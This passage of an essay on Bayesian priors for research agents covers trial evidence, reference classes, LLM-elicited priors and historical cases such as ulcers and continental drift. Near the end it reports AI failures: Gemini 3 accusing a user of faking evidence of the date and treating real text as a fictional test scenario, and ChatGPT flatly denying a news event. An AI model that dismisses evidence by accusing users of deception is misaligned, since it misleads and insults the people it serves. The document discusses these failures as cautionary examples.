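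A second announcement on the same day had no such support. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) released a draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, and reported that the mathematician Brian Conrad had studied it for months and that it was "so far looking good". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the draft ran to 940 pages and that about eight hours later Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models. One expert's careful reading is evidence, but long proofs with errors survive such readings fairly often, so it can't make an announcement like this much more credible.

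Persiflage, a number theorist who blogged about the draft in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), handled it in a way an agent could copy. He had doubted Masullo's earlier claims and called doubt "a healthy position" towards any claim of that sort, but he did not let his low prior lower his standards for criticism. When people sent him AI-generated lists of serious errors, he did not take them at face value, because chatbots often treat easily fixed faults as serious.

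Alpöge's account of the proof was partly untrue. He had written that a readable version would exceed 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called the figure a joke and that the real length is about 60,000. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) still gave 250,000 on 4 December. An agent that counted articles would have found the wrong number well supported, because they all took it from his note. The error didn't affect the proof, because nobody had accepted the proof on his word.

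## Where should the prior come from, and whose should it be?

A sceptic who gives a treatment a one-in-a-million chance of working and an enthusiast who gives it a 50% chance can accept the same trial and still disagree about whether the treatment works. A research agent also needs a prior, which it can take from a mechanism, the record of similar claims, experts or a language model's own estimate.

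### Mechanism and the CAST trial

A heart attack often leaves a patient with extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles and can turn into a fatal rhythm. In the 1980s doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, expecting fewer deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, 755 patients received encainide or flecainide and 743 received placebo, and the investigators stopped the trial early, after an average follow-up of ten months. Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5).

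The drugs suppressed the extra beats, and patients with many extra beats died more often. But it was a mistake to assume that suppressing those beats would reduce deaths. The beats might only be a sign of a damaged heart, and the drugs could themselves cause dangerous rhythms.

Knowing a drug's mechanism is more reliable for ruling out an effect than for predicting a benefit. Predicting a benefit requires knowing everything important that the drug does in the body, whereas a chemical effect of a 30C homeopathic remedy can be ruled out just by knowing that the pill contains none of the substance, since no chemical pathway can work without it. Even a good mechanistic argument deserves only moderate confidence. If it depends on three independent steps, each with an 80% chance of being right, the whole argument has about a 51% chance of being right.

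The philosopher Jeremy Howick uses the heart drugs to argue that statistical evidence should outrank mechanistic evidence. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* contrasts this with Bennett Holman's view that the episode was mainly a case of massive bias by the drugs' manufacturers and so can't show which kind of evidence is better.

Some evidence of harm existed years before CAST. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a 1980 trial in which 9 of 49 patients on a related drug, lorcainide, died, compared with one patient on placebo. The investigators attributed the difference to chance, and the results stayed unpublished until 1993. If the groups were about the same size and the drug was harmless, at least nine of the ten deaths would occur in the drug group only about 1% of the time. Chance was a possible explanation, but a weak reason to dismiss a warning about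 a drug for heart patients.

### The record of similar treatments

A reference class is a group of past cases similar enough to a new one that their success rate can serve as its prior. For a new treatment, the obvious class is other new treatments that reached a randomised trial. Cochrane's *New treatments versus established treatments in randomized trials*, by Djulbegovic and colleagues, examined 743 such trials with 297,744 patients. Slightly more than half of the new treatments did better than the established ones, but few did much better. On average, the new treatments reduced the odds or rate of the main bad outcome by about 9%. The sample covers less than 1% of all randomised trials and includes no commercially funded ones.

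The even split results partly from how treatments get into trials. Doctors may ethically assign patients at random only when they don't know which treatment is better. Patients apply a similar test. *When is it rational to participate in a clinical trial?* cites surveys in which fewer than 3% would accept random assignment if one treatment had more than an 80% chance of being better. Treatments that look clearly good or clearly useless rarely enter trials, so a prior near 50% suits the ones that do. It doesn't suit homeopathy, which reached trials because its supporters believed in it, while most scientists thought it could not work.

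A narrower class can be much more informative. *Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials* (Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar, 1994) describes a trial of the beta-blocker propranolol after heart attacks. Its designers looked at five earlier trials of similar drugs and assumed that propranolol would cut deaths by 28%, which it did. Such close agreement was lucky, since the earlier estimate had a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

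A reference class can also provide a prior for the size of an effect. Van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023), in *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, built one from 23,551 trials in Cochrane's database. For each trial they took the z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. It equals the true ratio of effect to standard error plus random noise with a variance of 1, so subtracting 1 from the variance of the z-statistics leaves the variance of the true ratios. They fitted four overlapping bell curves to the z-statistics and subtracted 1 from each curve's variance. The narrowest curve had a standard deviation of 1.17 and a variance of 1.37, which leaves a variance of 0.37 for the true ratios, or a standard deviation of 0.61.

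The true effects were small compared with the noise. The median trial had only 13% power to detect its treatment's true effect, far below the usual target. The next table shows the consequences for a trial drawn at random from the database.

| p-value | Median exaggeration of the effect | Chance that the direction is right | Chance that an identical trial is significant in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
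| 0.01 to 0.05 | 1.56 times | 95% | 37% |
| 0.005 to 0.01 | 1.41 times | 98% | 48% |
| 0.001 to 0.005 | 1.35 times | 99% | 58% |
| Below 0.001 | 1.16 times | nearly 100% | 86% |

These numbers depend on the choice of class. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) applied a similar method only to phase 3 trials against placebo, which usually test drugs that have already passed smaller trials. For a result with a p-value of 0.05, it divides the reported effect by 1.15. The same calculation for the whole Cochrane database gives a divisor of about 1.6. If a drug appears to lower blood pressure by 10 points, the estimate would be 8.7 points based on the phase 3 trials and about 6.3 based on the whole database.

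If an agent looked up a homeopathy trial with a p-value of 0.03 in the table above, it would report a 95% chance that the remedy has an effect in the observed direction, which is far too high. Van Zwet and colleagues set aside the possibility that a true effect is exactly zero because they consider it unreasonable for most treatments, but zero effect is the leading hypothesis for a 30C remedy. They also assume that the estimates are unbiased.

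In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) expect objections from both main schools of statistics, because both may refuse to treat a new trial as interchangeable with tens of thousands of others. They suggest using the database of those trials to set an upper limit on a treatment's chance of success when other information about the treatment is discouraging, and a lower limit when that information is encouraging.

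The philosopher Jacob Stegenga would assign a low prior to the claim that a treatment works, for nearly all of medicine. In *Medical Nihilism* (2018) he argues that highly effective treatments such as insulin and penicillin are rare, that doctors have abandoned many treatments they once trusted, and that most diseases are too complex for a single drug to fix. He adds that flexible methods and selective publication make positive trials likely whether or not a treatment works, so a positive trial should not raise a low prior by much.

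The Cochrane figures support Stegenga's low prior for large benefits, which are rare. They don't support a low prior for any benefit, since about half of the new treatments beat the old ones. His position avoids the double standard that homeopaths complain about, because it applies to every treatment. But it doesn't make homeopathy as plausible as drugs. A drug whose prior falls from 50% to 10% is still 100,000 times as probable as a one-in-a-million claim.

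### What experts expect

Statisticians can also interview specialists and turn their opinions into a prior. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe interviews in 1988 with ten specialists about neutron therapy for pelvic cancers. On average, the specialists gave neutrons a 26% chance of being better than standard radiotherapy by a worthwhile margin, and a 28% chance of being worse. Earlier randomised trials, which used different doses, had already strongly suggested that neutrons worsened survival. As a reference class, those trials predicted the interim result of the new trial better than the specialists did. The death rate under standard radiotherapy was about two-thirds of the rate under neutrons, and the investigators stopped enrolling patients.

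Prediction markets give experts a reason to be accurate. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) gave psychologists $100 each to bet on whether 44 published findings would replicate. A contract paid $1 if the finding replicated, so its price can be read as a probability. The average final price was 55 cents, but only 16 of the 41 replications completed in time succeeded (39%), so the traders were too optimistic on average. The prices still correctly predicted 29 of the 41 outcomes. A survey of the same people before trading was right for 23 of 40, and weighting their answers by self-rated expertise reduced that to 20. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* pools four such projects and finds a smaller advantage, with markets right 73% of the time and surveys 66%.

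Dreber and colleagues then worked backwards from the prices to estimate each hypothesis's probability before the first study. Suppose, for example, that the price is 55%, the replication has 90% power, and a false claim would replicate 2.5% of the time. The probability that the claim is true after the first study is then (0.55 − 0.025) / (0.90 − 0.025), or 60%, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Dividing by a likelihood ratio of 16 for the first study gives prior odds of about 0.09 to 1, or a prior probability of about 9%.

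Dreber and colleagues used the power and significance level of each study to calculate priors, which ranged from 0.7% to 66%, with a median of 8.8%. The first positive result raised the median to 56%. A successful replication then raised it to 98%, while a failed one lowered it to 6%. Dreber and colleagues suggest that the priors are low because top psychology journals favour surprising findings.

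The 9% is inferred using an assumed likelihood ratio for the first study. If a bias of 0.1 reduces that ratio from 16 to 5.7, as in Ioannidis's model, the 55% price in the example implies a prior of about 21%. An agent that uses the 9% and also penalises the first study for bias would treat bias inconsistently and end up too sceptical.

Knowing a subject well doesn't guarantee better forecasts. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast was informative but overestimated the effects. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the field didn't help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a similar pattern in forecasts for a trial that tested whether AI models help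 novices with laboratory biology. The median forecaster expected 27% of novices with a model to complete three core tasks, and 5% did. Superforecasters, people chosen for their record of accurate forecasts on many subjects, came closer than specialists in biosecurity or virology.

### A language model's own estimate

The easiest place for an agent to get a prior is its own language model. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) describes the method. The analyst gives the language model the study's topic, such as possible risk factors for a disease, and the statistical model that will be used to analyse the data. The language model then suggests a most likely value and a range for each effect.

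Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, tested priors elicited from language models on small samples, where a good prior should help most. On 18 problems chosen by a fixed rule, these priors improved predictions on six and worsened them on four. In a separate set of four benchmarks, the only clear gain was on New York housing data from after the model's training, where prediction error fell by 5.8%. That gain can't come from memory of the dataset, so the model had some general knowledge of what affects house prices.

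The models' stated uncertainty was much less reliable. Depending on the problem, their ranges contained the true values anywhere from 10% to 100% of the time. Zou and Liu got safer results by keeping the model's proposed value but using the data to set its weight. This reduced the harm from a wrong value to a quarter of what it was with a standard weak prior.

Asking a model again, or asking a different model, doesn't help much. Errors were correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rephrased questions and models from two companies, and the average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one. With a correlation of 0.95, averaging 20 answers reduces the typical error by only about 2%, whereas averaging 20 independent answers would reduce it by 78%. An agent that polls several copies of a model and treats their agreement as independent confirmation makes the same mistake as one that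 counts studies with a shared flaw as independent evidence.

For research agents, a more direct test is to ask models how an experiment will turn out. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) did this with 405 questions from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025. Models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 14% to 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. Models have improved since, so their accuracy figures are probably out of date. The difference in calibration, or how well confidence matches accuracy, is more worrying. Experts were right about 5% of the time when they thought an outcome could not be predicted without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time when they thought it was highly predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of how predictable they thought the outcome was.

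Background knowledge chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, but background the models wrote themselves often lowered it. An agent therefore can't count on improving its prior by listing everything it believes about a subject before estimating.

Drug trials are closer to the problem of an implausible therapy. In *CT Open*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict trial outcomes before any result was public. They searched thoroughly for leaks, and a check of 50 trials found only one doubtful case, which involved a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn. Simple statistical models trained on past trials matched the language models and sometimes beat them. Letting the language models look up similar completed trials gave small and inconsistent gains. An agent assessing a drug trial should therefore compare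 its own estimate with the success rate of similar trials, and should depart far from that rate only with good reason.

Models have done better on survey experiments. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 simulate Americans' answers in 70 experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with 476 measured effects. This high correlation shows that the model ranked the effects well, but not that it predicted their sizes accurately, because doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged.

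Realistic simulated answers don't guarantee an accurate estimate of a treatment's effect either. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found that models with similar errors in predicting individual people's answers could have very different errors in estimating the effect. Adjusting the prompts to make individual answers more realistic sometimes made the estimated effect less accurate.

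### Why common text is not probable truth

A language model first learns to predict text, so it learns how often people write something, which is different from how often it is true. People rarely write down dull truths, and sellers repeat false claims thousands of times. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested whether models assign impossible events lower probability than merely unlikely ones. For example, a car can't get a parking ticket from a brake but could conceivably get one from an explorer, even though the word "brake" appears near "car" much more often than "explorer" does. In comparisons like this, six small open models gave the possible event the higher probability only 23% to 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

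Scientific text is also biased because journals publish positive results more readily than null ones. Suppose researchers test 100 claims, of which 10 are true, with 80% power and a 5% significance threshold. They would expect 12.5 positive results and 87.5 null ones. If journals publish all the positives but only a fifth of the nulls, 42% of the published results are positive, although only 10% of the claims are true. A model that used the share of positive published results as its prior would set that prior about four times too high.

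A prior can also be too skeptical of new discoveries. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) used five language models to measure how improbable the text was in more than two million papers published after the models were trained. Papers that scientists had identified as surprising breakthroughs scored as more improbable. The models had learned what the field expected, which is useful, but an agent that treated improbable text as a sign of falsehood would reject some of the best papers.

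These results are about the probability of a string of words. When a user asks a model how likely a claim is, the answer also reflects later training and any reasoning the model does before answering, so it can be a much better estimate than the raw text probability. But the answer still depends on the same literature.

A model's prior also goes out of date. Suppose a claim deserved a probability of 5% when training ended, and two sound trials have supported it since, each with a likelihood ratio of 16. The probability is now 93%. An agent that reads a third such trial but still starts from 5% will report 46% instead of more than 99%. Some models have denied events that happened after their training ended. Retractions can make the prior too high instead, because the model may still rely on a paper that its journal has withdrawn.

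An agent that searches for newer trials to update its model's prior also needs to track which trials came out before the model's training ended. Those trials may already have shaped the prior, so updating on them would count them twice. The agent can instead start from a prior that doesn't include the trials, such as the base rate for similar treatments, and then count each trial once.

### Whose prior should count?

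Chemists and homeopaths have different priors about whether a 30C remedy works. Hansen and Kappel (2012), in *Pre-trial beliefs in complementary and alternative medicine*, ask whether anyone may legitimately disregard the homeopaths' prior when judging a trial. They accept that background beliefs must play a part, and find several attempts to justify ignoring the homeopathic community "surprisingly unsuccessful".

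Appeals to the majority or to expertise can fail to settle whose prior to use. Most homeopaths agree with each other, so the majority view on homeopathy depends on whose votes count. The expert view depends on whether the relevant experts are the people who study chemistry or the people who prescribe the remedies. Each appeal works only for someone who already trusts either the chemists or the homeopaths.

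A better approach is to ask what evidence each prior rests on. A homeopath who starts at 50% should be able to say which evidence raised the probability that high. If it was the earlier trials, they can't also count as new evidence. If it was patients who improved, that evidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because most minor illnesses get better without treatment. The chemist's low prior rests on experiments that have worked in many laboratories, including ones with no interest in homeopathy.

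This doesn't fully answer Hansen and Kappel, because a homeopath can deny that ordinary chemistry applies to shaken dilutions. But it replaces a dispute about which community to trust with narrower questions about evidence. It also explains why the two priors don't deserve equal weight. An agent that averaged 50% and one in a million would get about 25%, which neither side could defend.

### A sceptic and an enthusiast

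Spiegelhalter and colleagues recommend analysing a trial with a "community of priors" instead of choosing one. Anyone can derive two standard ones from the effect size in the trial's power calculation. The sceptical prior is a bell curve centred on no effect, with a 5% chance that the true effect is larger than that effect size. The enthusiastic prior has the same width but is centred on that effect size, which leaves a 5% chance that the treatment does harm.

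For many trials, the sceptical prior is equivalent to having seen about a quarter of the planned data, with no difference between the groups. The posterior is then a weighted average of those imaginary data and the real data. Spiegelhalter and colleagues measure effects by the hazard ratio, here the rate of deaths or relapses in the control group divided by the rate in the treatment group, so a ratio above 1 favours the treatment. They average the logarithm of this ratio.

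In the first example, doctors tested whether the drug misonidazole made radiotherapy for head and neck cancer more effective. The drug could cause severe nerve damage, so clinicians wanted a hazard ratio of at least 1.51 before they would use it. After 108 relapses the log hazard ratio was −0.108, slightly against the drug. The prior counts as 73 relapses:

**sceptic: (73 × 0 + 108 × −0.108) / 181 = −0.06**

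**enthusiast: (73 × 0.38 + 108 × −0.108) / 181 = 0.09**

These correspond to hazard ratios of 0.94 and 1.09. The paper gives 0.897 for the enthusiast, which doesn't match the logarithm it reports. In the second example, doctors tested levamisole with fluorouracil after surgery for bowel cancer. The observed log hazard ratio was 0.40 after 192 deaths, and a benefit counted as worthwhile if the hazard ratio was at least 1.33.

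| Trial | Prior | Hazard ratio after the trial | Chance of any benefit | Chance of a worthwhile benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misonidazole | Sceptical | 0.94 | 33% | 0.1% |
| Misonidazole | Enthusiastic | 1.09 | 72% | 1.6% |
| Levamisole and fluorouracil | Sceptical | 1.28 | 98.5% | 35% |
| Levamisole and fluorouracil | Enthusiastic | 1.44 | 99.9% | 74% |

The sceptic and the enthusiast agree that misonidazole isn't worth its side effects, and the Medical Research Council stopped the trial. Both are almost sure that the bowel cancer treatment does some good, but they disagree about whether it is good enough to use. The choice of prior can therefore matter for one question and not for another. An agent asked only whether the bowel cancer treatment works could answer yes without choosing between the priors, but if asked whether doctors should adopt it, the agent would have to report the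 disagreement.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues advise testing a positive result against the sceptical prior and a null result against the enthusiastic one, so that a trial stops early only when its results would convince a reasonable opponent. They thought the investigators in the bowel cancer trial might have continued it.

This sceptical prior is far too favourable to a claim like homeopathy. A bell curve centred on zero gives the treatment a 50% chance of doing some good before the trial starts, so it expresses doubt about large effects but not about whether there is any effect. Suppose the bowel cancer figures had come from a trial of a 30C homeopathic remedy. The standard sceptical prior would again lead to a 98.5% probability of benefit. A chemist would instead put nearly all the probability on exactly zero effect and leave one in a million for the bell curve. The data favour some effect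 over none by a likelihood ratio of about 6.6, which would raise the chemist's probability of an effect to only about 1 in 150,000. An agent that uses a ready-made sceptical prior for an implausible therapy has to add that concentration of probability at zero, because the bell curve alone leaves out the main reason for doubt.

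## When is dismissing a surprising result the mistake?

A chemist who gives a 30C homeopathic remedy one chance in a million of working can justify that number with a great many experiments. But doctors and geologists have also been very sure that surprising claims were false when they were true. People who think experts dismiss new ideas too quickly often cite three such claims.

| Claim | Main objection at the time | Announced | Widely accepted | Evidence that settled it |
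|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria cause most peptic ulcers (sores in the stomach or just below it) | The stomach is too acidic for bacteria, and excess acid explains ulcers | 1983 | About 1994 | Ulcers rarely came back once treatment had cleared the infection |
| Doctors' unwashed hands spread childbed fever | The fever has many causes, including bad air | 1847 | 1870s and 1880s | Germ theory, and bacteria found in the patients |
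| Continents move | No known force could move them | 1912 | Late 1960s | Magnetic stripes on the ocean floor |

### Ulcers and bacteria

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, noticed spiral bacteria in a sample of stomach tissue. *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (Thagard, 1997) describes what followed. Warren and a trainee, Barry Marshall, studied 100 patients and found the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in all 13 who had duodenal ulcers. Marshall submitted the result to an Australian conference, which rejected it while accepting 59 of 67 submissions. Martin Blaser, an American specialist in infectious diseases, heard Marshall speak in 1983 and thought he was a madman.

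Most doctors believed that acid kept the stomach sterile, and their theory of ulcers seemed to work. Atwood points out on Science-Based Medicine that acid-reducing drugs healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for placebo.

Both objections were weaker than they looked. Researchers had been reporting bacteria in stomachs, on and off, since the nineteenth century. If bacteria damage the stomach lining and acid makes the damage worse, reducing acid should also heal ulcers, so the drugs' success was little evidence against a bacterial cause. Still, finding the bacteria in all 13 patients showed only that the bacteria and ulcers occur together. The bacteria might have settled in tissue that something else had damaged.

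Marshall then swallowed a culture of the bacteria and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach, but no ulcer. A double-blind trial that he and Warren helped run in 1985 and 1986 was more persuasive. It enrolled 100 patients who had a duodenal ulcer and the infection. Within 12 months, ulcers returned in 84% of patients who still had the bacteria and 21% of those who no longer did. These were not the groups to which patients had been randomly assigned, so other differences between the patients could have contributed, but other teams reported similar results. In 1994, a US National Institutes of Health panel recommended treating ulcers with antibiotics.

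Sceptics, including Atwood, reply that acceptance was fairly quick, and the dates mostly support them. The panel reported eleven years after Warren and Marshall first published and six years after the relapse results appeared. Bacteriologists accepted sooner that the bacterium existed, because anyone could stain a sample and see it. Blaser became a leading researcher on *H. pylori*. David Forman, a cancer researcher who had called Marshall's idea "totally crazy", set out to disprove it and was persuaded.

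Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, describe how researchers in the mid-twentieth century prematurely abandoned the hypothesis that bacteria cause peptic ulcers. Most of the field had given up on the idea before the large 1954 study that is usually blamed.

A Greek general practitioner, John Lykoudis, revived it in 1958. Science-Based Medicine reports that he treated ulcers with a pill containing three antibiotics and eventually claimed nearly perfect results in 30,000 patients. In 1967 he proposed a trial in a state hospital, with 50 patients on his pill and 50 on conventional treatment. The authorities refused, and a disciplinary committee later fined him.

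Atwood thinks Lykoudis was treated unfairly, but notes how much he resembled Nicholas Gonzalez, an American doctor who promoted an alternative cancer treatment. Both relied on patients' testimonials, fought with regulators and asked for a trial. In the trial Gonzalez eventually got, patients who chose chemotherapy lived about three times as long as those who chose his regimen. Doctors couldn't have told the two men apart by their testimonials, so they had good reason not to believe Lykoudis, but much less reason to refuse him a trial. Antibiotics kill bacteria, nothing in chemistry ruled out infection as the cause, and 100 patients would have been enough to detect an effect anywhere near as large as the one he claimed.

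### Handwashing and drifting continents

Ignaz Semmelweis worked at the Vienna General Hospital, where doctors and medical students ran one maternity clinic and midwives ran another. In 1846 about 11% of the mothers in the doctors' clinic died, compared with about 3% in the midwives' clinic. The doctors, unlike the midwives, dissected corpses. In 1847 a colleague died of an illness resembling childbed fever after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying something from the corpses to the mothers, and he made them wash their hands in chlorinated lime. In 1848 the death rate in their clinic was 1.3%, about the same as in the midwives'.

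Critics could point out that death rates had always fluctuated. The rate in the doctors' clinic had been 16% in 1842 and 7% in 1845. Semmelweis blamed a single cause for a disease that most doctors attributed to many. He could not say what the harmful substance was, and he did not publish his full account until 1861. But the rate in 1848 was far below the earlier range, and the midwives' clinic provided a comparison group in the same hospital. He died in 1865, before most doctors accepted his conclusion. Joseph Lister's antiseptic surgery and Louis Pasteur's work on germs later supplied the missing mechanism.

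This was the worst mistake of the three, because the only drawbacks of handwashing were sore hands and the expense of some lime. The clinic had about 3,500 births a year, so handwashing would prevent some 350 deaths a year if Semmelweis was right. A doctor who gave him only a 5% chance of being right should still have expected it to save about 17 lives a year.

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined. Their coastlines fit together, and fossils of the same small freshwater reptile are found in Brazil and southern Africa. Physicists correctly calculated that the forces he suggested were far too weak to move a continent. He also thought Greenland was moving away from Europe by metres a year, when the real figure is about two centimetres.

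Wegener's critics mistakenly treated the failure of his mechanism as evidence that the continents had not moved. Many explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk into the ocean. That explanation also had a problem with its mechanism, because continental rock is lighter than the ocean floor and should not sink into it. Drift looked less plausible partly because geologists examined its mechanism more closely than they examined how land bridges could sink.

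In the 1950s and 1960s, surveys of the ocean floor found stripes of alternating magnetism parallel to the underwater ridges, in matching patterns on either side. New rock forms at a ridge, records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, and moves away on both sides. Because the field reverses from time to time, this produces matching stripes. They would be very improbable if the ocean floor stayed still, so the likelihood ratio was large. Within a few years of this discovery, most geologists accepted that continents move. Acceptance took more than fifty years in all, but for most of that time nobody had the instruments to collect the decisive evidence.

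### What a list of vindicated outsiders leaves out

Promoters of an implausible claim often cite Marshall, Semmelweis and Wegener as reasons to take it seriously. But people write books about the outsiders who were right and forget most of those who were wrong, so such a list doesn't show how often outsiders are right. Ten vindicated outsiders would be an impressive record out of twenty but a poor one out of ten thousand.

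Atwood gives some of the missing cases on Science-Based Medicine. In the early twentieth century, some psychiatrists became convinced that bacteria in the mouth caused insanity and treated patients by removing teeth, tonsils and sometimes colons. As a medical student in the 1970s, Atwood would have bet that Crohn's disease and rheumatoid arthritis would turn out to be infections. More than thirty years later, researchers with much better instruments had not found the microbes. In the same period, researchers traced Lyme disease, Legionnaires' disease and AIDS to infections, so medicine was not generally closed to the idea that microbes might cause disease.

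Rejection by experts is evidence for a claim only if experts reject true claims more often than false ones. Suppose they ridicule 50% of true surprising claims and 90% of false ones. The likelihood ratio for ridicule is then 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, so ridicule makes a claim somewhat less probable. The historical cases show that experts sometimes reject true claims, so their rejection doesn't prove that a claim is false.

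### Matching papers about two treatments

In *A randomized controlled study of reviewer bias against an unconventional therapy*, Resch, Ernst and Garrow (2000) tested whether experts judge unconventional treatments by a different standard. They wrote a short, methodologically sound but fictitious report of a placebo-controlled trial of an appetite suppressant. Its two versions differed only in the treatment, which was the drug hydroxycitrate in one and homeopathic sulphur in the other. They asked nearly 400 experts to review one version, assigned at random. The journalist Geoff Watts reported in *Times Higher Education* that the researchers invented an institute in Vienna to make the report convincing, and that one reviewer became suspicious after colleagues received nearly identical papers.

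Only 141 of the returned forms were usable. Reviewers rated the paper's importance on a scale from "trivial even if true" to "major contribution to knowledge in the field". The odds of a high rating were about three times as great for the hydroxycitrate version as for the homeopathic sulphur version, although the confidence interval barely excluded 1. Scores for the two versions did not differ significantly on eight specific qualities, including methodology and reliability.

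Reviewers who took the scale literally should have rated the homeopathic paper higher, because a true finding that homeopathic sulphur suppresses appetite would be astonishing. The reviewers rated it lower, probably because they doubted the finding was true. Green, in *Biased Reviewers?*, reasonably objected that the study ignored whether the unconventional treatment had any rational basis. If the methods scores really were equal, many reviewers did roughly what a Bayesian should do. They judged both trials by the same standard and still found the homeopathic claim less credible.

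The experts' doubt becomes a problem if it leads journals to reject sound papers for having improbable conclusions, because this keeps out evidence that could show the conclusions to be true. Garrow, however, told Watts that he was surprised how small the gap was, and he thought a good trial of an unconventional treatment would still have a good chance of publication. The study used one invented paper on one subject, and about two-thirds of the experts returned no usable form, so it gives only a rough idea of how large the bias is elsewhere.

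### Priors of zero and priors out of date

An agent can dismiss a claim too firmly because its prior is zero or out of date, because it treats not having heard of something as evidence against it, or because it explains the evidence away by inventing a story that someone is deceiving it. AI systems have recently made versions of all these errors.

The statistician Dennis Lindley warned against giving a claim a prior probability of zero, because no evidence can then raise it. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley's example was the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. It deserves a tiny probability, perhaps one in a million, because someone who gives it zero would not be persuaded even by an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese. The only exceptions are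 statements that are true or false by logic, such as 2 + 2 = 4.

A prior above zero can still be so small that no realistic evidence would overcome it. Gorski half-jokingly put the probability of homeopathy's dilution principle at 1 in 10⁶⁰, but the chance that someone who picks such a number has misunderstood the question is far higher than that. AI models can also be wrong about what is impossible. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) describes a fake-news detection test in which a language model judged a genuine video to be fake, partly because it treated 29 February 2024 as nonexistent, although 2024 was a leap year. If the date had been impossible, the model would have been right to reject the video whatever the footage showed.

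A stale prior was once reasonable but has missed later evidence. On 17 November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's model Gemini 3 a day before its release. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, the model's training data ended in 2024 and it insisted that the year was still 2024. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results, it accused him of uploading AI-generated fakes. He then noticed that its search tool was off. After he turned it on, the model found the current headlines and apologised.

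People normally use a model months or years after its training data end, so a model should start by assuming that the date is later than anything in those data. Even with a much worse prior, the model should have concluded that it was probably 2025. Suppose its prior for 2025 was only 10%, and it estimated that 5% of users would fake such evidence if it were still 2024. The likelihood ratio would be 20, and the probability that it was 2025 would rise to 69%.

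Telling a model the date may only partly solve the problem. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured a model's sense of the year by asking for it directly and by checking which verb tense the model used to continue phrases such as "In 2025 there". An instruction giving a different year changed the direct answer 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by the verb tense only 1.7% of the time. A model that states the right date may therefore still treat recent events as future events. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a writer who used Gemini 3 to edit a nonfiction newsletter found that the model treated the text in its reasoning as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date".

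### Treating "I have not heard of it" as "it is false"

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time, the magazine *Wired* asked the free versions of several chatbots why this had happened. According to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and said Maduro was still in power. Perplexity, a search service built on language models, also denied the capture. Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, notes that Claude and Google's chatbot got it right.

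The training data for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024, so it could not have included a record of the capture, whether or not the capture happened. The missing record therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1 and gave ChatGPT no reason to deny the event.

Searching and finding nothing would have been different. If a current news search had a 99% chance of turning up the capture of a president, an empty result would be a hundred times as likely if there had been no capture as if there had been one. Missing evidence counts against a claim only to the extent that we would expect to find it if the claim were true. An empty search may be almost no evidence against a claim about the side effects of a rare drug or an event in a remote village.

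Marcus found that ChatGPT gave the right answer a couple of hours later and suspected that OpenAI had patched the problem by hand. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre, offers a simpler explanation in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). It asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and the chatbot searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so ChatGPT probably failed earlier because it didn't search. Chatbots don't search for every question, because searching is slow and expensive, and the automated systems that control when they search sometimes make mistakes.

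A model can make this error even when it searches for evidence. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* also describes a model that looked for outside evidence about a video, found none, and counted that as evidence that the video was fake.

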